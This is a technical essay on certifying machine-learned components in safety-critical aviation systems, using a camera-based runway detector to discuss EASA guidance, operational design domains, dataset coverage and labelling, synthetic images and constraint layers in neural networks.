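# Controlling confidence in machine-learned components of safety-critical systems: data, domain knowledge, uncertainty, certification and human use

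## What confidence in a learned component means

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do other serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, car brakes and infusion pumps. Engineers have used software in such systems for decades, and they have fairly settled methods for showing that it does what it should. Those methods depend on somebody having first written down the intended behaviour. Some newer designs contain a component whose intended behaviour nobody has written down, because its task, such as finding an object in a camera image, is easy to illustrate with examples but very hard to specify.

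Such a part is a learned component: a bounded part of a system whose behaviour comes from a machine-learned model, together with the data processing the model needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, uses the name "AI/ML constituent" for it in a concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The model is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training is the process of setting them. In supervised learning, the form that matters most here, developers collect N inputs xᵢ, attach the right answer yᵢ to each, and choose a cost function L that measures how far the network's output f(xᵢ) lies from yᵢ. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make the average cost small:

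(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers normally freeze the weights at that point, and in operation the network only computes outputs. Each term in the sum belongs to a collected example, so the sum does not directly constrain what the network does with any other input, and this causes most of the difficulties.

### A runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) considers the task of finding the runway in a camera image taken during landing. A detector for this task takes one image and outputs a box around the runway (four numbers) and a score between 0 and 1. EASA's concept paper includes a real system of this kind, from the company Daedalean, among its use cases. The system serves small aircraft that fly by sight in daytime, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. It uses the detected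 runway to compute how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the intended glide slope, much as a radio landing system would.

The detector can miss the runway or put it in the wrong place. If it misses the runway, the crew lose guidance they may have been counting on, but they can notice the loss and either land by eye or climb away and try again. A misplaced runway is worse because the display looks normal. For example, if the aircraft is 2 kilometres from a runway 45 metres wide and the box sits one degree too far to the left, the guidance points about 35 metres to the left of the centreline (2,000 × tan 1°), some 12 metres beyond the runway's edge. An error that vanishes in the next frame does no harm, but a box that settles on a parallel taxiway can, because it can be just as steady as a correct one.

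### What certification requires of ordinary software

Before an aircraft system enters service, an authority has to certify it, which means accepting the developer's evidence that it meets the rules. In Europe, that authority is EASA (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). The standard for airborne software is DO-178C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how far a neural network can satisfy it. "Assurance" in the standard means the planned, systematic work that gives people good grounds for believing that a product meets its requirements.

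How much of that work a developer must do depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level, so it depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. The level may be low if the runway detector draws a box on a screen for a pilot who is already looking out of the window, but it will not be low if an autopilot uses the same box to steer close to the ground.

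### Why the usual evidence does not carry over

DO-178C requires a trace in both directions between requirements, source code and tests. This trace reveals requirements that no code implements, and code that may do something no requirement asks for. "Find the runway when the sun is low" is a sensible requirement for the runway detector, but nobody can point to the weights that implement it, because the learning algorithm set all the weights together to reduce one average error. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights to particular functions, and they conclude that a learned model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives.

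Structural coverage also breaks down for neural networks, because testers can reach full coverage with one image and still know almost nothing about the detector. To measure structural coverage, testers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the source code ran. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and decision coverage checks that every branch went both ways. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition inside a decision changes the outcome on its own. If no test reaches a piece of code, either the code hides an unintended function, or the requirements or tests are incomplete. But a neural network's code is mostly plain arithmetic, and nearly all of it runs whatever the image shows. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems tested, a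 single randomly picked input covered 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units.

To fix this, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Their neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They also built a tool that alters inputs both to raise this share and to make several networks with the same task disagree. The tool found thousands of wrong behaviours in 15 networks, so the method clearly works for finding faults. But an assurance argument needs a measure of how thorough the tests were, and it is much less clear that neuron coverage provides one. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports early experiments on natural inputs that found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of misclassified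 inputs in it.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes another obstacle to applying MC/DC to neural networks, which depends on the non-linear function in each neuron. If the function is a smooth curve such as tanh, the code contains no branches and full coverage is trivial. If it is the common ReLU function, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron adds a branch. The number of branch combinations then doubles with each neuron, making full coverage intractable.

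How serious the failure is depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every objective that applies at level D, the lowest level at which a software failure still affects safety. They propose training the network as part of system design and handing the finished model to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing trace does not prevent compliance. This seems a fair reading of the standard, but it works by putting the network in a layer that level D does not cover. The weights are no easier to trace, and the objectives for low-level requirements do apply at levels A to C.

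Better analysis tools may narrow the gap, but part of it comes from the reason for using machine learning at all. Dario and colleagues observe that developers mostly turn to learned models when they have examples but no full specification. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing aerospace standards for their compatibility with machine learning, and Werner and colleagues consider those standards insufficient now that data, rather than requirements, drives development. EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The whole system still needs conventional requirements, but the evidence for the learned component has to come from the data, the training and the checks on the trained model.

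### Where a claim about performance applies

The claim that a detector finds the runway means little without the conditions under which it holds. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which the component must perform as required. EASA expects it to list operating parameters with their ranges, distributions and dependencies. An invented ODD for the runway detector might cover daylight approaches to hard-surface runways, between 300 metres and 5 kilometres from the threshold, with a minimum sun height that is greater when the approach faces the sun. Car makers use "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle may drive itself, while EASA, as Werner and colleagues point out, calls the system-level conditions the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for the component. The component's ODD needs finer detail because developers also use it to select and check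 their data.

Generalisation is performance on inputs that developers did not use in training. EASA's definition also requires these inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data. A detector trained on summer images can generalise well in this sense and still fail when it snows.

Robustness is the ability to perform acceptably despite perturbed inputs or adverse conditions. A narrow version, which EASA lists as the stability of a model f, can be stated mathematically: if two inputs are close, ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then the outputs are also close, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. Pei and colleagues report a violation in which a steering network correctly output a left turn for one road image but a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

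Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data met in operation. Dario and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in how a scene looks because of weather, lighting or the sensor, from semantic shift, a change in what the scene contains. For the runway detector, a new camera would cause covariate shift, and a closed runway marked with large painted crosses would cause semantic shift if the training images included no such crosses. Shift can happen well inside the ODD if the dataset doesn't cover all of it. Shift alone also doesn't show whether an output is wrong, since a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, as shown in earlier work by Guerin and others that Dario and colleagues cite.

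### Score, evidence and trust

An engineer who is "confident in the detector" may mean any of three things, and it is worth being pedantic about which.

The confidence score is the number the model attaches to one of its outputs, here a box in an image. The same computation produces both the box and the score. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the score is calibrated, meaning that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Dario and colleagues note that deep networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong.

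Assurance confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the component is safe enough. The claim covers a whole range of situations, normally the ODD, so the confidence does not change from frame to frame, however high the component's score. It can change when new test results come in or someone discovers a flaw in the data.

Trust is how a person acts on a component's output, such as whether a pilot follows its guidance, checks it or ignores it. Trust is justified when the person's reliance matches what the component can do in that situation. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs.

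An invented example shows how a runway detector's score, the evidence that it works in the current conditions, and the pilot's trust in it can differ. Suppose the developers tested the detector on thousands of approaches in dry daylight but on almost none with wet ground at dusk. One wet evening, it marks a shining taxiway as the runway with a score of 0.97, despite the lack of evidence for those conditions. The pilot notices in time, but now distrusts the detector and ignores its correct guidance at noon the next day, in dry sunshine, where the evidence is strong. After a month of uneventful landings, the pilot trusts the detector enough to stop looking at the score, and follows its guidance one hazy morning when the score has dropped to 0.40.

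The three kinds of confidence affect one another. If tests show that the score is well calibrated throughout the operational design domain (ODD), a pilot has a reason to take it into account there. If no such tests exist, a pilot may trust the score on a cockpit display without good reason.

### Confiance.ai

The French industrial programme Confiance.ai takes its name from *confiance*, which means both confidence and trust. It started in 2021 as the technological part of a national effort to secure and certify systems based on AI. *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021) presents the programme, gives its budget as 45 million euros over four years and sorts its scientific challenges into three groups. System engineering covers how to qualify components, how to build them "with controlled trust" and how to embed them in working products. Learning data covers how to qualify the data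 and knowledge used in training, and how to construct them so that they raise confidence in the result. Human interaction covers a system's users as well as its designers and certifiers, who must judge a component before its users do.

The research institute IRT SystemX led the Confiance.ai programme with about fifty partners, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. Its *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes some of the industrial trials. At Renault, an AI system for inspecting the welds on vehicle frames had already proved feasible, but quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds. In response, the partners evaluated its robustness, explanations and monitoring. Air Liquide's system for counting gas bottles made errors at night and in rain or snow. The company removed the droplets and flakes from the images and converted night scenes to day,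 without retraining the counting model, and reported precision above 98%. This is a neat way to handle covariate shift, but counting bottles is not a safety-critical task.

The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. Its closing white paper, Morvan's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), presents an end-to-end method for designing, integrating and evaluating machine-learned components, and states that the programme did not address generative AI. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the programme produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which the partners applied to about a dozen industrial cases. These cases included both autonomous landing and sentiment analysis of social media, so their number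 is weak evidence of readiness for the strictest assurance levels. The association, a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025, now maintains the method and the tools and publishes them under open-source licences.

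## Specifying and checking the training and test data

A mistake in the training data can become a fault in the learned component, and a mistake in the test data can hide that fault. Developers therefore have to write down what the data must contain, collect and label it, divide it into separate sets, and check each set against those requirements.

### Describing the operating conditions

The requirements start from the operational design domain (ODD), but EASA lets developers choose how to write one. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a method that starts with a concept of operations, a document describing who will use the system, for what, and in which scenarios, including some outside the system's limits. Developers use this document to derive a table for the whole system, in which each row includes or excludes one condition. The rows fall into three groups: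 scenery, environment (mainly weather) and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the aircraft itself. The developers then break the system into functions, decide which of them a learned component will perform, and identify which rows matter to that component.

The component's own table has a fourth group, for parameters that come from other parts of the system, and two extra columns. One column gives the expected distribution of each parameter and the other gives the sensor that measures it. An invented excerpt for the runway detector might look like this:

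| Group | Attribute | Status | Value | Distribution | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Threshold stripes | Included | Painted and visible | On every runway | Camera, indirectly |
| Environment | Falling rain or snow | Excluded | Any | None | None on board |
| Environment | Sun height | Included | Above 10°, or 20° when facing the sun | As in daytime traffic | None; computed from time and place |
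| Dynamic | Sideways angle from the centreline | Included | −4° to 4° | Bell-shaped around 0° | Satellite navigation, during data collection only |
| Operating parameter | Camera exposure time | Included | 0.1 to 5 milliseconds | As the camera sets it | Camera |

The aircraft cannot measure some of these conditions in flight. Developers have to record them while collecting the data, or nobody can check later whether the dataset covers them.

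The method assumes that an attribute missing from the table has no effect, and developers must validate that assumption. This reliance on validation seems to me the method's weakest point, because the final check is a review by experts, who may not guess what a neural network will depend on. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, suggest also looking for such dependencies after training. They sort the features of a scene by how much each should matter. A runway's shape and main markings are essential. Tyre marks may help, but the detector must also work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should not matter, so if an analysis of the trained model shows that it does, the training data probably needs to change.

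### From distances to pixels

The detector's input is an image, so developers have to translate distances and angles into image properties. Cappi and colleagues describe the aircraft's position and orientation by six parameters. The aircraft may be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) before the point where it aims to touch down. It may be up to 4° to either side of the centreline and between 2.2° and 3.8° above the ground, as seen from that point. Pitch ranges from −8° to 0°, and yaw and roll from −10° to 10°. These ranges form the "generic landing approach cone".

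Ordinary camera geometry does the translation. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, use images 1,024 pixels wide with a field of view of 60°, which gives a focal length f of 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. A runway of width W straight ahead at distance d then spans about

w = f · W / d

pixels. For a runway 45 metres wide, that is 7 pixels at 6 kilometres and 143 pixels at 280 metres. So a requirement to work from 6 kilometres is also a requirement for training images in which the runway is 7 pixels wide.

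Cappi and colleagues then set four kinds of data requirement. The source must suit the purpose, the labels must be accurate, and the dataset must be complete and representative.

### Counting combinations

Completeness is how fully a dataset covers the relevant parts of the ODD. One way to measure it is to divide each parameter's range into bands and count the combinations that contain at least one image. For example, five bands for each of the six cone parameters would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for a single runway. Adding three yes-or-no conditions (low sun, wet ground, approach facing the sun) would raise the number to 125,000.

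Random sampling fills these cells slowly. If developers draw 30,000 positions uniformly from the 15,625 geometric cells, they should expect about 15% of the cells to stay empty (e^(−30,000/15,625) ≈ 0.15).

Software testers facing such numbers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different parameters occurs together at least once. The six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of bands, which makes 375 in all. One image accounts for 15 of these, so the developers need at least 25 images. In fact 25 are enough. Number the bands 0 to 4, let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and assign the six parameters the bands

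b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b (modulo 5).

Any two of these six values determine a and b, so for any two parameters, each pair of bands occurs exactly once. Covering every combination of all six parameters would take 15,625 images instead of 25. However, for any three parameters, the 25 images include only 25 of the 125 possible combinations of bands.

The three yes-or-no conditions show why this matters. Four images cover all twelve pairs of values:

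| Sun | Ground | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wet | Away from the sun |
| Low | Dry | Facing the sun |
| High | Wet | Facing the sun |
| High | Dry | Away from the sun |

No image combines a low sun, wet ground and an approach facing the sun. This combination produces the strongest glare, and a wet taxiway could shine like a runway. Pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum, but somebody who knows the operation still has to add the dangerous combinations explicitly.

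### Why one dataset may not serve both purposes

Representativeness is how closely the frequencies of conditions in a dataset match those in operation. The definition that Cappi and colleagues take from aviation standards work requires a dataset to cover the full range of each parameter and match the parameter's specified distribution. Read literally, this definition has a gap because it applies to each parameter separately. If each of the three conditions above held half the time, the set of four images would pass regardless of glare.

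Even with a better definition, completeness and representativeness call for different test sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare occurs on one approach in 1,000, and that the detector fails on 20% of glare images and 0.5% of all others. A representative test set of 10,000 images contains about ten with glare. The chance that the detector handles all ten correctly is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the developers could miss a serious weakness. A test set in which 10% of the images show glare would reveal the weakness, but the detector's average error rate on it would be 2.45%, almost five times the 0.52% expected in operation.

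Developers can repair the average by measuring the error rate eₖ in each condition k and weighting it by wₖ, the condition's share of real operations:

e = Σ wₖ · eₖ

This makes it possible to answer both questions with an enriched test set, provided that somebody knows the weights and has thought of the conditions. The average should also not be the only result reported, because a pilot who encounters the glare faces an error rate of 20%, whatever the yearly average is.

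EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, calls this trade-off necessary because a model learns rare cases properly only if developers amplify them. It says developers should set the balance in the operational design domain (ODD) and document their justification.

### Collecting images: the LARD datasets

The best-documented public data for the runway task is LARD, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built it largely with Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen viewpoint. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 real images taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. The public record of *LARD* lists a larger collection, with over 17,000 synthetic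 and more than 1,800 real images.

Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues, who use LARD as their worked example, restricted the ODD to clear daylight. They also restricted it to images in which the aircraft is on approach to only one runway, so that the detector does not have to choose between parallel runways. Such restrictions are legitimate if the system's designers accept them and the aircraft is operated within them. But they reverse the intended order, in which the operation determines the data, and they can exclude a lot of traffic. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

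Their LARD 2.0 therefore covers 260 of the world's busiest airports and nearly 980 runways. It contains about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. For each runway and source, the generator draws 30 positions uniformly within the ODD, whereas the first LARD added bell-shaped noise around the centre of each range. Uniform sampling favours completeness because it reaches the edges of the cone more often, but bell-shaped sampling is probably closer to how aircraft fly.

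LARD 2.0 also has images from just outside the ODD, with at least one parameter beyond its limit but within twice the permitted range. Werner and colleagues observe that a component's ODD may end up wider than the system's and that this can improve the model. Bougacha and colleagues tested this idea with two detectors, one trained to find only the runways inside the ODD and the other trained on those just outside it as well. Of the 8,178 runways just outside the ODD, the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808.

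They scored both detectors by average precision (AP), which rises as a detector finds more runways and falls as it draws more false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box closely enough, and a perfect detector scores 100. Inside the strict ODD, the detector with wider training scored 62.7 against the other's 69.7, largely because every runway it found in the outer band counted as a false alarm. When the researchers stopped penalising those detections, the scores were 69.8 and 68.8. For a landing aid, I would choose the wider training, since an aircraft that drifts slightly out of the cone still needs guidance.

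### How wrong labels limit a test

Synthetic images take little work to label. Someone records the coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and software projects them into every image of that runway. An error in the coordinates therefore affects the labels in every image. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that its coordinates were typically wrong by a few metres. At 280 metres from the runway, a 5-metre error moves a corner's label by about 16 pixels.

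The sources also place imagery and terrain slightly differently from one another, so the team built a separate corner database for each source. They rendered every runway end from directly above, discarded poor images by hand, located the threshold stripes with a detector, and converted the pixel positions into coordinates. They had trained the detector on 500 hand-labelled images, so the labels for one learned component depend on a second learned component, the detector, which also needs checking.

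Label errors are common even in famous datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, about 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Label errors at this rate matter a great deal for a component that must be wrong less than once in a thousand times, though they hardly matter when models make errors on 20% of the images.

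Take a simple yes-or-no task, such as whether an image contains a runway. Let e be the detector's true error rate and η the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the detector disagrees with the labels at a rate of

d = e(1 − η) + η(1 − e)

With η = 3.3%, a perfect detector disagrees with 3.30% of the labels, and a detector that is wrong once in a thousand images disagrees with 3.39%. To tell the two detectors apart, the developers would have to know η to within a tenth of a percentage point, however many images they test.

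Without independence, the data supports only the bound |e − d| ≤ η. Even a detector that agrees with every label could then be wrong on 3.3% of images. This could realistically happen when the same process labels both the training and test sets. For example, if a labelling tool places every runway 5 metres too far to the left, the detector will learn the offset, and the test will count the shifted positions as correct.

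Developers often re-examine only the images on which the detector and the label disagree. This corrects some labels but misses any mistake that the two share. A better audit also includes a random sample of the images on which they agree, which a second person labels by another method without seeing the detector's output.

### Splitting the data and checking each set

Developers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. The first LARD has about 450 training images per runway, many of them nearly alike, so a random split would put images very similar to most test images into the training set. A detector could then score well by memorising airports. LARD 2.0 splits its data by airport, with about half for training and half for testing.

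Ducoffe and colleagues deliberately make one exception to the split by airport: for five runways, they provide synthetic images for training and real ones for testing. If a detector finds these runways in synthetic images but misses them in real ones, the cause cannot be an unfamiliar airport. Even a split by airport leaves some dependence between the training and test sets, which still share rendering software and labelling tools.

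Cappi and colleagues checked the finished sets by plotting the aircraft positions to see whether they filled the cone, mapping the airports, and comparing the position, shape and size of the runways in the training and test sets. The distributions were similar, but there were only a few large runways, so the detector had few training examples from the last moments of an approach. The runways in the real images were also slightly too far to the bottom right, apparently because the cameras were in cockpits. The comparison between the sets relies on the test set representing the ODD faithfully. Most of the test set came from the same generator as the training set, so the two could match closely while both differed from real approaches.

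MLEAP looked for more general methods. EASA initiated the project, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They reviewed more than 80 references, identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tried the most promising methods on small datasets before applying them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones.

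Almost none of the available tools measure completeness or representativeness directly, so the consortium had to work with more general quantities. One of them is entropy. If a share pₖ of the images falls into band k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

and it is highest when the images are spread evenly over the bands. Other methods measure how similar the samples are, or which neurons they activate. According to EASA's report, no method could isolate even a subset of the influencing factors, and all of them needed careful interpretation by experts. Methods for classification tasks were reasonably mature, but those for speech were much less so, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no useful results.

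I think the deeper reason, beyond a shortage of tools, is that measuring how much of a domain a dataset covers requires knowing the domain's full extent. That is possible for drone collision avoidance, where the network replaces a lookup table of about 600 million points and the ODD is fully known. But nobody can list every image that a landing aircraft's camera might produce. High entropy doesn't solve this either. The four images in the earlier table have the highest possible entropy for every condition and every pair of conditions, and they still miss the glare.

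Standards offered limited help when MLEAP ended in May 2024. ISO/IEC 25012, a general data-quality standard from 2008, does not include representativeness among its fifteen attributes. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning was still in draft. Its examples of completeness and representativeness covered single features, such as postal codes, but not images with thousands of interacting pixels.

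Whatever checks they use, developers need a record of where each image came from and what happened to it. In LARD 2.0, a scenario file stores the runway, camera position, orientation, date and time of each view, so anyone can recreate the view in another tool. The record should also include rejected images. The scenarios specified nearly 150,000 images, but roughly a quarter failed quality control, in some cases because the terrain model put the camera inside a hillside. This problem probably affects mountain airports most, and a count of the remaining images would not reveal it.

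### Synthetic images and real cameras

The case for synthetic data is strongest for conditions that are rare or dangerous to fly in. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested it on real photographs. They had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports, taken by an aircraft with cameras, and generated 10,000 synthetic ones from 199 airports with the simulator X-Plane 12. Their test sets contained 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images, all from eight airports that the training data did not include. The AP scores were:

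| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| Real and synthetic, day only | 65.3 | not reported |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real day, synthetic day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training with synthetic night images nearly tripled the score on night images, even though the training data included no real ones. A training method designed to make the network represent real and synthetic runways similarly added less than half a point at night, which is too little to mean much with 200 images.

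The daytime result is harder to interpret. Training on synthetic images alone worked as well as training on real ones, but the synthetic images came from ten times as many airports. Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, found that airport location was the most critical parameter to vary, so variety may have compensated for a lack of realism. The detector had also already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The night score of 43 is still far below the daytime score. No detector in the study was trained on real night images, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from imperfect simulation and how much from the difficulty of the task.

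Tests between simulators cannot replace tests on real images. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of their five sources. The detector trained on all five did best on average, and the one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on every other source. Chigot and colleagues, however, got good daytime results on real images with a detector trained on X-Plane images. The two studies used different detectors and different images, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a detector's performance on images from other simulators is a poor predictor of its performance on real ones.

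To count synthetic test results as evidence, developers need to show that a failure rate measured on synthetic images predicts the rate on the aircraft's own camera. The most direct way is to fly a sample of approaches, render each one in the simulator with the same position, time and weather, and compare the detector's results pair by pair. The comparison should cover each important condition separately, because a simulator may reproduce dry conditions at noon well but wet conditions at dusk badly. It should also cover the kinds of error, because similar error rates are a coincidence if the detector misses runways in synthetic glare but mistakes taxiways for runways in real glare. Cappi and colleagues left justifying synthetic images against real ones to future work. Developers most need synthetic data for the rarest conditions, which are also the ones with the fewest real flights to check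 it against.

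## Building domain knowledge into learning

Simulated images are one way to put knowledge into a learned component, because the simulator already contains the geometry of cameras and runways. Engineers usually know much more, such as that heavier aircraft take longer to stop and that a traffic light does not show red and green together. A network trained only on examples may never learn such facts, and even if its outputs are consistent with them throughout the test set, they may not be on other inputs.

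In *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues define informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists separately from the data and enters the process explicitly. Their survey sorts methods by the knowledge's source, its form (such as an equation, a logic rule or a simulation) and where it enters the process. Developers can add knowledge through the training data, for example by including simulated images. They can also build it into the model's structure. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters all over an image, which builds in the assumption that a runway looks much the same wherever it appears. Developers can also add a term to the training loss that encodes the knowledge, or check the finished model's outputs against known facts and discard those that contradict them.

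Where domain knowledge is added matters for assurance. Extra data and loss terms influence what the network learns without restricting what it can output, whereas a suitable structure or output check limits the possible outputs regardless of what the network has learned.

### Penalties in the loss

The usual way to put knowledge into the loss is to add a penalty for breaking a constraint:

total loss = data loss + λ · constraint violation

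The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for a violation. Measuring a violation requires only an input and the network's output, so, as von Rueden and colleagues note, developers can also apply the penalty to unlabelled examples.

A one-number example shows why a penalty only discourages violations. Suppose that a faulty label gives the value 10 for some input, while physics allows at most 8. With squared terms, training looks for the output y that minimises

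(y − 10)² + λ · max(0, y − 8)²

and the minimum lies at y = (10 + 8λ) / (1 + λ). That gives 9 for λ = 1, about 8.18 for λ = 10 and about 8.02 for λ = 100. No finite weight brings the output down to 8. A penalty that grows linearly, λ · max(0, y − 8), does reach 8 once λ is at least 4, but the result still applies only to this one input. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that developers usually compute penalties on samples from the dataset, so the constraint holds at best for similar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs, where the knowledge would help most, get the least benefit.

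The weight is also hard to choose. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) call tuning it challenging and critical for performance, and add that soft constraints can change the solution substantially no matter how well they are tuned.

### Projecting a prediction onto a constraint

A hard constraint is one that the output cannot break. One way to enforce it is to add a final layer that replaces the network's raw output y_raw with the nearest point in the set C of permitted outputs:

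y = argmin over z in C of ‖z − y_raw‖²

Take the runway detector, and suppose for this invented example that satellite navigation tells the aircraft it is 2 kilometres from a runway 45 metres wide. With the focal length of 887 pixels used earlier, the runway should span 887 × 45 / 2,000, or about 20 pixels. The network puts the left edge at pixel 500 and the right edge at pixel 526, which makes the runway 26 pixels wide. The constraint is

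right − left = 20

and the raw output violates it by 6. The nearest permitted pair splits the correction equally, so the left edge moves to 503 and the right edge to 523. If the designers allow for navigation errors and accept any width from 18 to 22 pixels, the projection stops at the nearest limit, with edges at 502 and 524.

Suppose the true edges are at 500 and 520. The exact projection then moves the left edge, which was correct, 3 pixels away from its true position and halves the right edge's error from 6 pixels to 3. The combined error falls from 6 pixels to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Whenever the permitted set is convex and contains the truth, projecting onto it never moves the output as a whole further from the truth.

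But the projection leaves the centre of the runway at pixel 513. Sideways guidance depends on the centre, so the constraint does not reduce the error that matters most in this task. A box on a parallel taxiway would have exactly the right width but stay on the taxiway. A wrong constraint makes the result worse. If someone has entered 45 metres for a runway that is 30 metres wide, the layer will stretch every correct box from 13 pixels to 20.

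### What "by construction" means for newer layers

For constraints that are linear in the output, such as the one above, a short formula gives the corrected point exactly. Other constraints need repeated steps. Grontas and colleagues alternate between two simpler projections to reach a point in any convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. After a finite number of steps, their layer satisfies the equality constraints but may still violate the inequalities slightly, and more steps reduce the violation.

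Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the idea to curved constraints. At each step, their method replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations around the current output and corrects the violation r:

y_new = y − Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here J holds the slopes of the constraints, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a damping term that shortens the step. Without damping, each step has to run parallel to the boundaries of constraints that the output already satisfies, and if those boundaries are curved, this can prevent the output from ever reaching the permitted set. In the runway example, ε = 2 halves the violation at every step, so it falls from 6 pixels to 3, then 1.5, and to 0.006 after ten steps, but never reaches zero.

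They prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if a permitted output exists, the constraints are smooth enough, and the slopes always indicate a way to reduce the violation. They also report tight adherence to the constraints without loss of optimality on a nonlinear control problem. A safety argument that relies on "hard" constraints therefore needs a tolerance, a number of steps, and a check that the conditions of the proof hold for the constraints in question. A tolerance of 0.006 pixels is harmless for a runway edge, but a strict limit needs a margin larger than the tolerance.

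The correction layer should also be active during training. Otherwise, the network learns to produce good raw outputs that the layer then makes worse. But according to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), researchers understand little about whether training still converges to the true solution when the layer changes the raw output a lot.

### Physics-informed and hybrid models

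Physics-informed neural networks apply the penalty method to differential equations. Suppose a network should give an aircraft's speed v at time t after touchdown, and that in a simplified model the aircraft slows at a rate proportional to its speed, from 70 metres per second. The loss is

(v(0) − 70)² + λ · average of (v′(t) + k · v(t))²

where k is a known constant and the average runs over a set of sampled times. The network needs no measured speeds after the first one, because the equation supplies the rest.

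Training such a network can fail even when the equation is right. One cause is that differentiation magnifies rapid errors. An error shaped like sin(ωt) changes v′ by ω · cos(ωt), so at ω = 100 its squared contribution through v′ is 10,000 times that of an equally large error at ω = 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has to take steps small enough to keep the rapid errors from growing, so it corrects the slow ones very slowly. Another cause is that v = 0 satisfies the equation. A network whose output starts at 70 and drops to zero before the first sampled time has a total loss of zero, although it describes an aircraft that stops instantly.

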